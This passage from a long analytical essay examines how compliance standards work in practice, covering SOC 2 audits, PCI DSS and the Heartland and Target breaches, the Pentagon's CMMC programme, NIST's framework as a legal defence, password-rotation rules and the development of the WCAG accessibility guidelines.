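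Defenders of the system reply that a bad auditor will not last, because knowledgeable customers will reject a report that looks copied and the company that bought it will have wasted its money. Thoropass, which sells audits, argues that audit firms that cut corners fail their peer reviews by other accountants and lose credibility. Several of Delve's clients did announce within days of the accusations that they were moving to other providers or hiring independent auditors.

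But reputation worked in this case only after a leak. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a customer who sees only one cannot tell that hundreds of others have the same wording. Some customers may not look closely anyway, if all they need is a document for their files.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that examining one file is often not enough. When a peer reviewer finds warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, the AICPA's new guidance suggests comparing about five reports from different partners in the firm to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA also planned, from June 2026, to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process.

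Accreditation does a similar job for ISO/IEC 27001. A national accreditation body examines a certifier's records, sends assessors to watch some of its audits, and can withdraw its accreditation. A lenient certifier therefore risks losing business, but only if customers insist on accredited certificates, because an unaccredited certifier can legally sell a certificate that looks much the same.

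## Security rules enforced by contracts, purchasing and courts, since 2004

A company can do business without an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, though it may lose some customers. A shop that takes card payments has less choice about following the card industry's security standard, because its contract to accept cards requires it. The US Defense Department has also tried to use contracts to hold its suppliers to a security standard. Several American states offer companies some protection from lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework.

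### From the card network to the shop

Card fraud resembles the problem of the unsafe heater. If thieves copy card numbers from a shop's computers, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the cost, because they have to refund their customers and replace the cards. The shop has little reason to prevent the theft unless somebody makes it pay.

In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council they founded in 2006 maintains it. The standard has 12 main requirements, divided into roughly 250 detailed ones. For instance, a merchant must encrypt card numbers before sending them over the internet, replace default passwords on equipment, and install critical security patches within a month.

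Visa normally contracts with the shop's bank, known as the acquirer, rather than with the shop, and it holds the acquirer responsible for the shops it serves. The acquirer's contract with the shop requires the shop to follow PCI DSS and to reimburse the acquirer for any penalty that Visa imposes. After thieves broke into the systems of the shoe and clothing retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two banks, and the banks took the money from Genesco. To try to recover it, Genesco had to sue Visa, with which it had no contract.

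The largest merchants, with more than six million transactions a year on one network, need a yearly on-site assessment. They usually choose and pay an outside assessor that the council has approved, as companies do for ISO/IEC 27001. Smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many also need an outside scan of their internet connections every three months.

At first many merchants ignored the standard. In December 2006 Visa offered American acquirers $20 million in rewards for getting their merchants to comply. It also announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown compliance by a deadline in 2007. By Visa's figures, the share of the largest American merchants that had shown compliance rose from about 12 per cent early in 2006 to 77 per cent at the end of 2007. The standard had changed little, so the rewards and fines probably explain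 most of the increase.

### Two breaches at compliant companies

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. Intruders got into its corporate network in late 2007 by typing database commands into a form on a web page, and spent about six months finding a way from there into its payment processing network. In April 2008, while they were looking, an outside assessor found Heartland compliant with PCI DSS. The company announced the breach in January 2009. The thieves had taken data from about 130 million cards, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle with Visa's card issuers alone.

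The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive. In November, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network and put malicious software on its tills. The software copied card details from the tills' memory, where they were briefly unencrypted. In less than three weeks it collected about 40 million card numbers. Target's monitoring software had raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time.

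Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said in March 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies that month and put it back in May, after a new assessment. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors had let his company down.

Richey's claim may well have been true, since a company can pass an assessment in April and forget a patch in May. But it is weak evidence that the standard works, because a useless standard could have almost as good a record as an excellent one. Suppose that a company has a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of 250 requirements on a given day, and that failures are independent. It then meets all 250 on only about 8 per cent of days, because 0.99^250 is about 0.08. If thieves chose their victims without regard to compliance, investigators would find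 about 92 of every 100 victims in breach of the standard.

A fair test would compare companies that had a breach with companies that did not, and examine both equally closely. But forensic investigators spend weeks at a company that has lost data, while an ordinary assessor works from samples. Investigators also know that something went wrong, and with 250 requirements they can usually find one that the company failed. Whether the company had complied also affected who paid, because Visa's rules let issuing banks recover their losses when a merchant had violated the standard in a way that could have let thieves in.

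The telecoms company Verizon, which both assesses merchants and investigates breaches, found lower compliance among companies that had lost data. This is some evidence in the standard's favour, although differences in scrutiny could explain part of the gap. Verizon's yearly payment security reports also give the share of assessed organisations that met every requirement at an interim check, before fixing any problems the assessors found.

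| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20.0% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

The sample changed from year to year, so the changes in the results may partly reflect which organisations hired the assessors. But even in the best year, close to half of the organisations missed at least one requirement. Visa's much higher figures are consistent with this, because Visa counted merchants that had passed their yearly assessment, and many of them did not stay compliant until the next one.

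The networks found a simpler way to deal with counterfeit cards. From October 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card in an American shop that had no chip reader, the loss generally fell on the shop's side. If the shop had a reader but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank paid. Nobody had to audit the shop, since the transaction record showed how the customer had paid. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen by more than two-thirds. Some of the fraud moved to online shops, where a chip does not help. The method also works only when somebody can trace a loss to one missing safeguard, which is not possible for most data breaches.

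### Defence contractors grade themselves

A manufacturer of aircraft parts may hold drawings that are not secret but would still be useful to a foreign air force. The US government calls such material controlled unclassified information. Defense Department contracts required companies that held it to meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a NIST publication, by the end of 2017. By accepting the contracts, companies in effect promised to meet them, and usually nobody checked whether they did.

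In July 2019, 18 months after the deadline, the department's inspector general reported that contractors in a small sample did not consistently protect the information. Some failed to require strong passwords or a second proof of identity at login, which are basic measures.

From November 2020, contractors had to submit a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance, so the worst possible score is −203. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government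 to get paid.

The law can therefore punish a false score severely, but somebody has to discover it first. In this case a whistleblower inside the company helped the government.

### The rise and suspension of CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department established in 2019, was supposed to replace trust with inspection. Most companies that handled controlled information would face the same 110 requirements as before, but would have to prove they had met them. After several redesigns, the first phase began in November 2025 and relied largely on self-assessment. The second would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. The department estimated that about 80,000 of its 220,000 to 300,000 suppliers would need one (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

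Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported in May that there were around 100 assessors and that experts thought thousands were needed. To certify 80,000 companies every three years, each of the 100 would have to complete about 267 assessments a year, or more than one every working day.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase. It said the programme had created prohibitive costs and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. The first phase stayed in force, and the department can still require self-assessments for both basic and more sensitive information (Alspach 2026, *CMMC*). Government assessors still examine selected companies.

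The department thus returned to relying mainly on scores that companies give themselves, just as companies were losing confidence in those scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors, conducted for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-assessed score (maximum 110) | +33 | +51 |
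| Very or extremely confident that the score is accurate | 89% | 65% |
| Completely prepared for certification | 1% | 1% |

CyberSheath has an interest in showing that contractors need help, but the fall in confidence is large. In May the contractors still expected an outside assessor in November, so many had probably begun to look at their own systems more carefully, which could explain the fall. If so, the threat of inspection did some good before any inspections took place.

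Opinions on the suspension partly followed people's interests. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of the over 1,100 respondents to its consultation supported the suspension, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Assessors asked how the government would now know whether suppliers followed the rules. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, wanted more flexible requirements for universities, according to Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. Katie Arrington had run the programme in its early years and later served as the department's acting chief information officer. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, defended the programme and argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

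Davies made two objections besides cost. First, a certificate records a company's security at one moment, while threats change constantly. Second, CMMC protects data but does not address keeping production lines running during an attack, which may matter more to a department that needs the parts. The first objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the self-assessments that replaced the inspections.

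The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security firm's commentary, summarises an investigation of 997 responses to the consultation, 509 of them from the defence industry. Companies often complained about software licences, special systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect, and some complained about assessment fees. Apart from the fees, most of these costs come from the 110 requirements, which had been in contracts for years. In many cases, a company that cannot afford certification because it must first buy the protections has been saving money by not meeting its contract. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* also suggests that difficulty in meeting the existing standards was part of the reason for the halt.

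The burden on small companies is still real. In CyberSheath's survey, contractors budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance, which is a lot for a machine shop with 20 employees. The C2 purchasing rule had required little beyond what computer manufacturers already sold, but many small defence suppliers were far from meeting the 110 requirements.

By the end of October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). They included clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive documents, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had not approved any of them or set a new date. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey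 by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards certification or already had it.

### A framework becomes a legal defence

Courts and regulators can enforce security without writing a detailed standard. After a company loses its customers' data, they can judge whether its security was reasonable. Companies want to know in advance what counts as reasonable, and many lawyers have looked to NIST for the answer.

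In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. It organised security into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation describes its present practices in a "current profile" and the practices it wants in a "target profile", then works to close the gap between them. The second version, published in February 2024, added a sixth function, "govern", which covers who makes security decisions and how. It was also meant for all organisations, not just those that run critical infrastructure.

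Under Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act, a business sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. These frameworks include several NIST documents and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The defence covers negligence and similar claims, but not breach of contract. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws, while Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages. None of these laws penalises companies for not following a framework.

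Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks lawmakers have misunderstood what NIST wrote. His paper *NIST's Software Un-Standards* argues that the framework does not set a minimum that a court could apply. The framework lists many desirable outcomes, and each organisation chooses which to include in its target profile. One outcome is that the organisation deals with newly discovered vulnerabilities or documents them as accepted risks. For details, the framework refers to another NIST publication, which calls for fixing vulnerabilities within "organization-defined response times".

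Suppose two hospitals learn of the same serious flaw in their patient records system. One has set itself a limit of three days to install the patch and does so on the second. The other has set a limit of a year and has done nothing when thieves exploit the flaw in the eighth month. Both have followed the item, because each is within the limit it set. A judge therefore could not use the item to decide whether eight months was reasonable.

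### Why NIST stopped setting software standards

Choi concludes that good software practice varies too much for one agency to define it in a uniform rule, and sees NIST's retreat as evidence of this rather than of carelessness. NIST had tried to write firm standards for federal computing after Congress told it to in 1965. In the first ten years it spent nearly four-fifths of its budget for this work on standards and guidelines, but published only 27 standards, many on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties. It issued another 97 in the following decade. It has since withdrawn nearly all of them.

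Encryption is the main exception. NIST's Data Encryption Standard of 1977 lasted two decades. To replace it, NIST held an open competition and published the winner in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which companies and governments around the world adopted. Choi thinks something about encryption makes it easier to standardise. One likely reason is that two computers must use the same cipher to exchange messages, so an encryption standard is partly an interface standard, like a container's corner fitting. A laboratory can also check exactly whether a program encrypts a test message correctly. A rule such as "respond to vulnerabilities" doesn't specify an interface, and a laboratory can't test compliance with it as exactly.

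Even a security standard could spread a weakness. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator for making encryption keys, although several cryptographers suspected that the National Security Agency had planted a flaw in it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 supported the suspicion, and NIST told people to stop using the generator.

Choi also cites critics of an earlier NIST programme on which the framework drew. They said that the risk management required of federal agencies under a 2002 law had become a paperwork exercise. Reported security incidents rose by more than 1,120 per cent between 2006 and 2014, but this is poor evidence that the programme failed, because attacks increased everywhere and better monitoring also raises the count.

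### The case for flexibility

Defenders of the framework can answer that a dentist and an electricity company face different threats, and a rule strict enough for the electricity company would be absurd for the dentist. Courts already handle such differences in negligence cases by judging what was reasonable in the circumstances. Among the scholars Choi discusses, William McGeveran finds that the NIST framework and independent industry standards agree on the core of what good security requires. Scott Shackelford, Anne Boustead and Christos Makridis find that American state laws are converging on the NIST framework and a shorter, more concrete list of security controls. On this view, a court can compare a company with its peers even if no document specifies a number of days.

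The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator of consumer data security, has taken a similar approach. Its staff wrote in 2016 that the framework was useful and consistent with the commission's own cases, but that a company could not really "comply" with it, because it was not meant to be a checklist. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies for unreasonable security. In 2015, in a case over three breaches at the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could bring such cases without first publishing detailed rules.

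In 2018 another appeals court limited the FTC's flexible approach. The commission had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonably designed security programme. The court threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD what to do or stop doing, so no judge could later decide whether the company had obeyed. The FTC has since written more specific orders. Its settlement with Wyndham had already avoided this problem by requiring yearly assessments against PCI DSS. Nevada had gone further in 2009 by making compliance with PCI DSS a legal duty for businesses that accept cards.

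These cases support part of Choi's argument. "Reasonable" can work as a test for judging past conduct, when a court has the facts of a breach, but it works badly as an instruction or a promise of immunity. Ohio's law has the same problem, since a court still has to decide whether a security programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework that lets each company choose its own targets. The law may protect businesses less than they think, or it may protect companies that set very low targets. Choi wants lawmakers to accept that several different practices may be reasonable and to look beyond a central agency for ways of judging them. He thinks a stricter NIST standard would fail.

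### The 90-day password

A detailed standard is easier to enforce than a flexible one, but its details can go out of date. For many years security rules required people to change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. But thieves usually use a stolen password at once, and people forced to keep choosing new passwords tend to make small, predictable changes, such as turning "Summer2016!" into "Autumn2016!".

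In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied forced password changes using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. If they knew a previous password, they could find the next one in fewer than five guesses for 17 per cent of the accounts. NIST's 2004 guidance had encouraged regular changes, and Bill Burr, who wrote it, later said he regretted much of it. In June 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop forcing periodic changes and to require a new password only when there was evidence that somebody had stolen the old one.

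PCI DSS kept its rule that passwords must be changed every 90 days in a version that remained valid until March 2024, almost seven years after NIST changed its advice. The current version still requires this where a password is the only protection on an account, unless the company continuously analyses the account's security. A merchant that followed NIST's advice in 2018 could therefore fail its card assessment unless it documented some other protection and persuaded the assessor that it was good enough, which was more trouble than making everyone change their passwords.

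*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cybersecurity expert at a workshop on lessons for AI recommended updating standards in small steps as threats change. NIST did this with passwords, but its new advice could not alter contracts that cited another organisation's standard. Ohio's law handles revisions better, because when a recognised framework changes, a business must adopt the changes within a year to keep its legal defence.

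## Writing the web accessibility guidelines, since 1997

NIST could correct its password advice by rewriting a few paragraphs. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which explain how to make websites that disabled people can use, have been harder to revise because the web has grown from pages of text and links into shops, banks and video services since work on them began.

### How a blind person uses a web page

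A blind person usually reads the web with a screen reader, a program that turns the screen's contents into synthetic speech or braille. Listening to a whole page from the top would take too long, so most users jump around it with the keyboard. In common screen readers, the H key moves to the next heading, and the Tab key moves to the next link, button or form field. Pressing Enter then works like a mouse click.

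A screen reader works from a page's code, not from the picture on the screen. The code should identify headings and buttons as such and give each one a name. If this information is missing, the page can look perfect and still be unusable for someone who relies on a screen reader. Suppose a railway company builds a ticket page with four such faults.

| On the screen | In the code | What a blind customer hears |
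|---|---|---|
| A picture of a basket that leads to the checkout | An image with no text alternative | "Link", then perhaps a meaningless file name |
| "Departure date" printed next to a box | A text field with no label attached | "Edit, blank" |
| A green "Buy" button | Plain text that runs a script when clicked | "Buy", but the Tab key skips it |
| "Choose your seat" in large bold type | An ordinary paragraph | Nothing, if she is jumping between headings |

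A developer could repair most of these faults in minutes, for example by adding the words "Shopping basket" to the image's code. But someone who tests the page with a screen and a mouse will never notice them. The company loses one sale, while the customer may be unable to buy a ticket at all. Accessibility guidelines are therefore a quality standard, like the one for the heater's wiring. They also depend on an interface standard, because a text alternative helps only if browsers and screen readers can find it in the code.

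### Version 1.0 and the HTML of 1999

W3C, the web standards consortium, announced its Web Accessibility Initiative in April 1997. A working group started that October on "Understanding Web Access Issues", which it later renamed the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), according to the history in W3C's proposed *Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* (2026).

WCAG 1.0 came out in May 1999, with 14 guidelines and 65 checkpoints. Each checkpoint had a priority from 1 to 3. A site conformed at level A if it met every priority 1 checkpoint, at AA if it also met every priority 2 checkpoint, and at AAA if it met all the checkpoints.

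Many checkpoints concerned HTML, the language of web pages, as it was in 1999. Some were workarounds for faults in the software of the time. One asked web authors to put a printable character between neighbouring links until "user agents" (browsers and similar programs) could show the links separately. A developer reading this in 2004 had to find out whether the fault still existed. The guidelines also gave little help to people making PDF documents or Flash animations.

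The group took on WCAG 2.0 in 2001 under a charter due to end in May 2002. It was still working on it in 2005, when it received a new charter that W3C extended six times. WCAG 2.0 appeared on 11 December 2008, more than nine years after the first version.

### Rules that do not name a technology

WCAG 2.0 has four layers, and the top layer consists of four principles. *How we want to make WCAG better* (de Vries, 2026) explains them with examples. Content must be perceivable, so a video needs captions for people who cannot hear it. It must be operable by people who do not use a mouse. It must be understandable, with clear error messages, for instance. It must also be robust enough to work with many browsers and screen readers.

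The principles are divided into 12 guidelines, and the guidelines into 61 success criteria. Each criterion is a statement that a tester can judge true or false of a page, and it does not mention HTML or any other technology. Techniques, the lowest layer, explain how to meet a criterion in a particular technology.

For the basket picture, the principle is "perceivable" and the guideline is to provide text alternatives. The success criterion requires a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image, and one technique specifies which piece of HTML code to put it in. Only the criterion is binding, so W3C can add a technique for a new technology at any time without reopening the standard or affecting any law that cites it. The container committee similarly fixed the loads a box had to bear and let manufacturers choose the material.

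The criteria have three levels. Captions for recorded video are level A, captions for live video are AA, and sign language is AAA. The working group insisted that the levels do not rank disabled people's needs, since every criterion is essential to somebody. The levels also reflect what website owners can manage, and W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole sites because some content cannot meet it. To conform at a level, a page must meet every criterion at that level and below, so a page with one missing text alternative fails.

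### The revolt of 2006

The group published what it hoped was a nearly final draft on 27 April 2006 and gave the public 34 days to comment. Joe Clark, a Canadian accessibility writer who had fallen out with the group, attacked it in *To Hell with WCAG 2*, an essay in the web design magazine *A List Apart*. The draft called a web page a "web unit", and with its two supporting documents it ran to 450 pages. The supposedly simpler guide to the standard was more than twice as long as the standard itself.

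Clark's most serious charge was that the group had sacrificed the needs of people with learning disabilities to make the rules testable. WCAG 1.0 had called for clear and simple language. The new draft dropped this, presumably because testers would disagree about whether a text was clear. Clark blamed a fixation on automated testing, and pointed out that makers of testing software sat on the committee. He also noticed that the group promised "high inter-rater reliability" in the draft without defining it, and asked whether that meant six out of ten testers had to agree, or eight, or all of them.

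Many readers shared Clark's frustration. The Web Standards Project's *A review of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0* (2007) recalled general dissatisfaction "or just plain bewilderment". A developer replying to Clark in lachy.id.au's *WCAG 2.0* found the documents tedious and often extremely hard to follow, but said that Clark, though he had raised real issues, had in several cases not explained what the problem was.

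The group took a year to answer, in W3C's *Summary of Issues, Revisions, and Rationales for Changes to WCAG 2.0* (2007).

| Complaint | Answer in May 2007 |
|---|---|
| Nobody can understand the terms | Replaced "web unit", "authored component" and others, and added a short reference guide |
| Site owners can declare a whole technology as their "baseline" and ignore users who lack it | Only technologies that work with screen readers and similar tools count towards conformance |
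| An example encourages owners to exclude difficult material, such as video | Removed the example |
| Level AAA requires only some of its criteria | Required all of them |
| The draft neglects people with cognitive disabilities | Added three criteria, raised the level of others, and admitted that needs remained unmet |
| Pages no longer need valid HTML | Refused |

The group argued that a page can contain invalid HTML without creating any barrier for disabled people. Clark knew this, but he thought that the developers who took care to write valid code were the ones who also understood accessibility. He may have been right about the developers of 2006. But if a standard requires valid code, developers who know nothing about accessibility will write it too, and it will no longer be a useful sign that a developer understands accessibility. The group kept a weaker criterion that code must be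 free of serious structural errors, then removed it from version 2.2 in 2023 because browsers could by then handle such errors.

In May 2007 Judy Brewer, who ran the accessibility initiative, announced that the changes were large enough to send the document back a stage. ISO, by contrast, had planned to discuss objections to Britain's security code after the vote. W3C's approach delayed the standard but won over its loudest critic. On the day of publication, Clark (2008) wrote to the group that "you took the advice and fixed the standard". He admitted that he had not studied the final text and suggested that the group disband.

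People with cognitive disabilities got less than they had asked for. More than 40 organisations signed one formal objection on their behalf, according to *Safe on Paper*, an essay by pawn002, who developed a tool for checking colours. The essay argues that a right to comment is worth much less than a seat in the working group.

### Testing a shade of grey

The rule on text contrast shows what testability can achieve. At level AA, text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, or 3 to 1 if the letters are large. The ratio is

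(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for light reflecting off the screen. Black on white has a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21, the highest possible.

The group derived the threshold from older standards for computer displays, which recommended a contrast ratio of 3 to 1 for people with ordinary eyesight. It multiplied this by 1.5 to compensate for the contrast sensitivity that people typically lose by the time their vision has declined to 20/40, which is common at around age 80.

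The colour code #777777 is a medium grey whose red, green and blue parts each have a strength of 119 out of 255. Dividing 119 by 255 gives 0.4667. A second step corrects for the uneven way screens turn such numbers into light: ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 is about 0.1845. Because all three parts are equal, this is also the grey's luminance. On white, the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48, so the text fails.

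The grey #767676 is one step darker, at 118. Its luminance is about 0.1812 and its ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312, or 4.54, so it passes. Hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart. Any threshold produces cases like this, but unlike a rule that text must be "easy to see", it ensures that two people who check the same colours will always reach the same verdict. It also lets a program check thousands of pages overnight, and a designer check a colour scheme before anyone has built the site.

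The contrast formula is precise, but it leaves out some of what affects how people see text. It gives the same result if the text and background swap colours, although people do not perceive light text on dark exactly as they do dark text on light. It also ignores the thickness of the letters, apart from the single concession for large text. The American researcher Andrew Somers developed a rival formula, the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA), which tries to model perception more closely. Black text on white scores about 106 on the APCA scale, and the recommended minimum for columns of body text is 75. The two formulas give sharply different results for the same medium grey.

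| Colours | WCAG 2 ratio | WCAG 2 verdict for body text | APCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| #777777 text on white | 4.48 | Fails | 71 |
| White text on #777777 | 4.48 | Fails | 77 |
| #777777 text on black | 4.69 | Passes | 31 |

WCAG 2 passes the pair that APCA rates least readable of the three and fails the other two. Critics call this kind of pass a false pass for people with low vision.

*Safe on Paper* describes how its author's colour checker spread through several US federal agencies, where people learned which colours passed but not why. The author wanted to add APCA, but a team that followed its advice and chose white text on #777777 would break the official rule. Adding the newer guidance beside the old took years of negotiation with the people responsible for liability and compliance. The essay offers no measurements of how well people with low vision read the disputed colours,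 so it is better evidence of how hard a rule is to change than of which formula is right. The group that was evaluating APCA for WCAG 3.0 became inactive, and in the draft that W3C (2026) published in September, the contrast algorithm is still "yet to be determined".

### Whether following the guidelines helps

Contrast is one criterion among dozens. Two studies asked the broader question of whether the guidelines cover the problems that disabled people actually meet.

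Britain's Disability Rights Commission published a study on WCAG 1.0 in 2004. Researchers at City University in London asked 50 disabled people to carry out 913 tasks on 100 websites, such as finding a particular piece of information. Participants succeeded in 76 per cent of the tasks overall, but blind participants succeeded in only 53 per cent. The participants ran into 585 problems, and the researchers judged that about 263 of them (45 per cent) involved no violation of a WCAG checkpoint.

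W3C disputed that figure and replied that its guidelines covered 95 per cent of the problems, counting its separate guidelines for browsers as well as those for web pages. This is a fair defence of W3C's work as a whole, since a website owner cannot repair a browser. But it would not have reassured an owner who had been told that meeting WCAG would make the site usable, and the participants were stuck wherever the fault lay.

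Christopher Power, André Freire, Helen Petrie and David Swallow repeated the exercise for WCAG 2.0 in 2012. They watched 32 blind people use 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. The success criteria covered 50.4 per cent of them. About a sixth of the covered problems occurred even though the website had used a technique that W3C recommended.

The criteria covered about 697 of the 1,383 problems, and in roughly 116 of those cases the recommended technique had already failed. Even perfect compliance, with every technique working in the other 581 or so cases, would have left 58 per cent of the problems unsolved.

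Many of the problems that the criteria did not cover were ones that sighted people also have, such as slow pages, broken links and information that was not where the user expected it. But a sighted person who lands on the wrong page can see this at a glance, whereas a blind person may have to listen for a minute to find out. This is a reason for accessibility guidelines to cover such problems, although one can argue that they should deal only with barriers that affect disabled people in particular. The percentages count a small annoyance and a problem that stops the user completely as equal, so they do not measure how much of the total difficulty the criteria would remove. De Vries, who is helping to edit WCAG 3.0, still thinks that version 2 works remarkably well for its age.

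### Whether experts agree on a pass

The group eventually answered Clark's question about testers by aiming for criteria on which at least 80 per cent of knowledgeable people would reach the same conclusion. Giorgio Brajnik, Yeliz Yesilada and Simon Harper tested this in 2010 by having 22 experts and 27 novices evaluate four fairly complex pages. About half of the success criteria fell short of 80 per cent agreement. The experts missed 32 per cent of the true problems, and 20 per cent of the problems they reported were false. Novices missed 49 per cent, and 42 per cent of their reports were false.

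In a larger analysis published in 2012, average agreement among 25 experienced evaluators was between 70 and 75 per cent. The best arrangement, combining the reports of two experts who had worked independently, caught at most 76 per cent of the true problems.

Text alternatives illustrate why experts differ. An earlier 2026 draft of WCAG 3.0 from W3C describes a test in which the evaluator hides the image, puts the text in its place and checks whether the meaningful content is still there. Suppose a news photograph shows two presidents shaking hands after a summit, and the text alternative is "Two men in suits". A program can confirm that the text exists, but one expert may fail it because it leaves out who the men are, while another may pass it because the article underneath names them.

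Four pages are a small sample, and real auditors often discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. But one person's audit is clearly weaker evidence than the precise wording of the criteria suggests. The disagreement among experts also supports part of the group's case in 2006. If experts cannot agree on whether an image has an adequate description, they would probably have agreed even less on whether a whole page was written clearly. Leaving out the rule on clear writing made the standard more reliable, but less helpful to the people who needed that rule most.

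### Adding to version 2

WCAG 2.0 appeared a year after the first iPhone and was designed mainly for desktop computers. Version 2.1, published in June 2018, added 17 success criteria, mostly for phone users and people with low vision or cognitive disabilities. One requires that people can read text on a narrow screen, or greatly enlarged, without scrolling sideways along every line. Another extends the contrast rules to icons and the parts of charts.

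Version 2.2, published in October 2023, added nine more requirements. Buttons and links must generally be at least 24 by 24 pixels, or have enough space around them, so that people with shaky hands can hit them. A login page must not depend on remembering a password or solving a puzzle unless it offers an alternative or some help, and letting a password manager fill in the box is enough.

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 left the existing criteria almost unchanged, so a site that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0. This suits governments, many of which cite a particular version in their laws. It also makes it far easier for the group to add criteria to version 2 than to fix existing ones. With a new contrast formula, for example, some pages that now pass would fail. By de Vries's count, level AA now involves 55 criteria, up from 38 in 2008.

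### Tiers, assertions and a receding date

Work on a fundamental redesign began around 2016. In April 2022 the group confirmed it would continue with WCAG 3.0 instead of making further versions of WCAG 2, according to W3C's *WCAG 3 Timeline*. The new standard is supposed to cover apps and virtual reality as well as web pages, and to do more for people with cognitive disabilities.

The group has had most trouble with conformance. Under version 2, a page with one poor text alternative fails, and so does a page that a blind person cannot use at all. A site that goes well beyond AA gets little credit for it. *WCAG 3 update* (Campbell, 2026) describes two competing goals. The standard should be easy for governments to adopt, which favours a single set of requirements that is the same everywhere. It should also encourage organisations to do more than the minimum, which favours several levels. In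 March 2026 the group was still proposing three levels of conformance, but the September draft has only one, with optional "reporting tiers".

| Tier | What a product must meet |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | Requirements that prevent immediate injury or unreasonable financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk |
| 2. Foundational access | Also those whose failure can stop a disabled person from proceeding |
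| 3. Conformance | Also those whose failure can hinder a disabled person (all core requirements) |
| 4. Bronze | Also some supplemental requirements and assertions about content |
| 5. Silver | More of these |
| 6. Gold | Also assertions about the organisation |

The core requirements are comparable to levels A and AA of version 2.2, with additions for low vision, hearing and cognitive disabilities. The number of extra items needed for bronze, silver and gold is undecided. Regulators could in theory require a higher tier for institutions such as hospitals or schools.

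An assertion is a public statement that an organisation has followed a procedure, such as training its staff or testing a product with disabled users. User testing could find the slow pages and misplaced information that the success criteria missed in 2012. But assertions come closer to a management-system standard, because they describe what the organisation did rather than what its website is like. W3C (2026) acknowledged in its March explanation of the draft that independent testers cannot verify the work behind them. The scores that American defence contractors gave their own security are a reason for some caution about such statements, at least once a contract depends on them.

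The web accessibility specialist Eric Eggert criticised the September draft within days, in *WCAG 3's road to hell is paved with supplemental requirements*. Eggert, who used to work at W3C, thinks its groups tend to reinforce their own opinions and sometimes undervalue outside criticism. Clark wrote a harsher version of this in 2006. The record of level AAA also gives reason to doubt that many organisations will bother with requirements beyond those needed for conformance.

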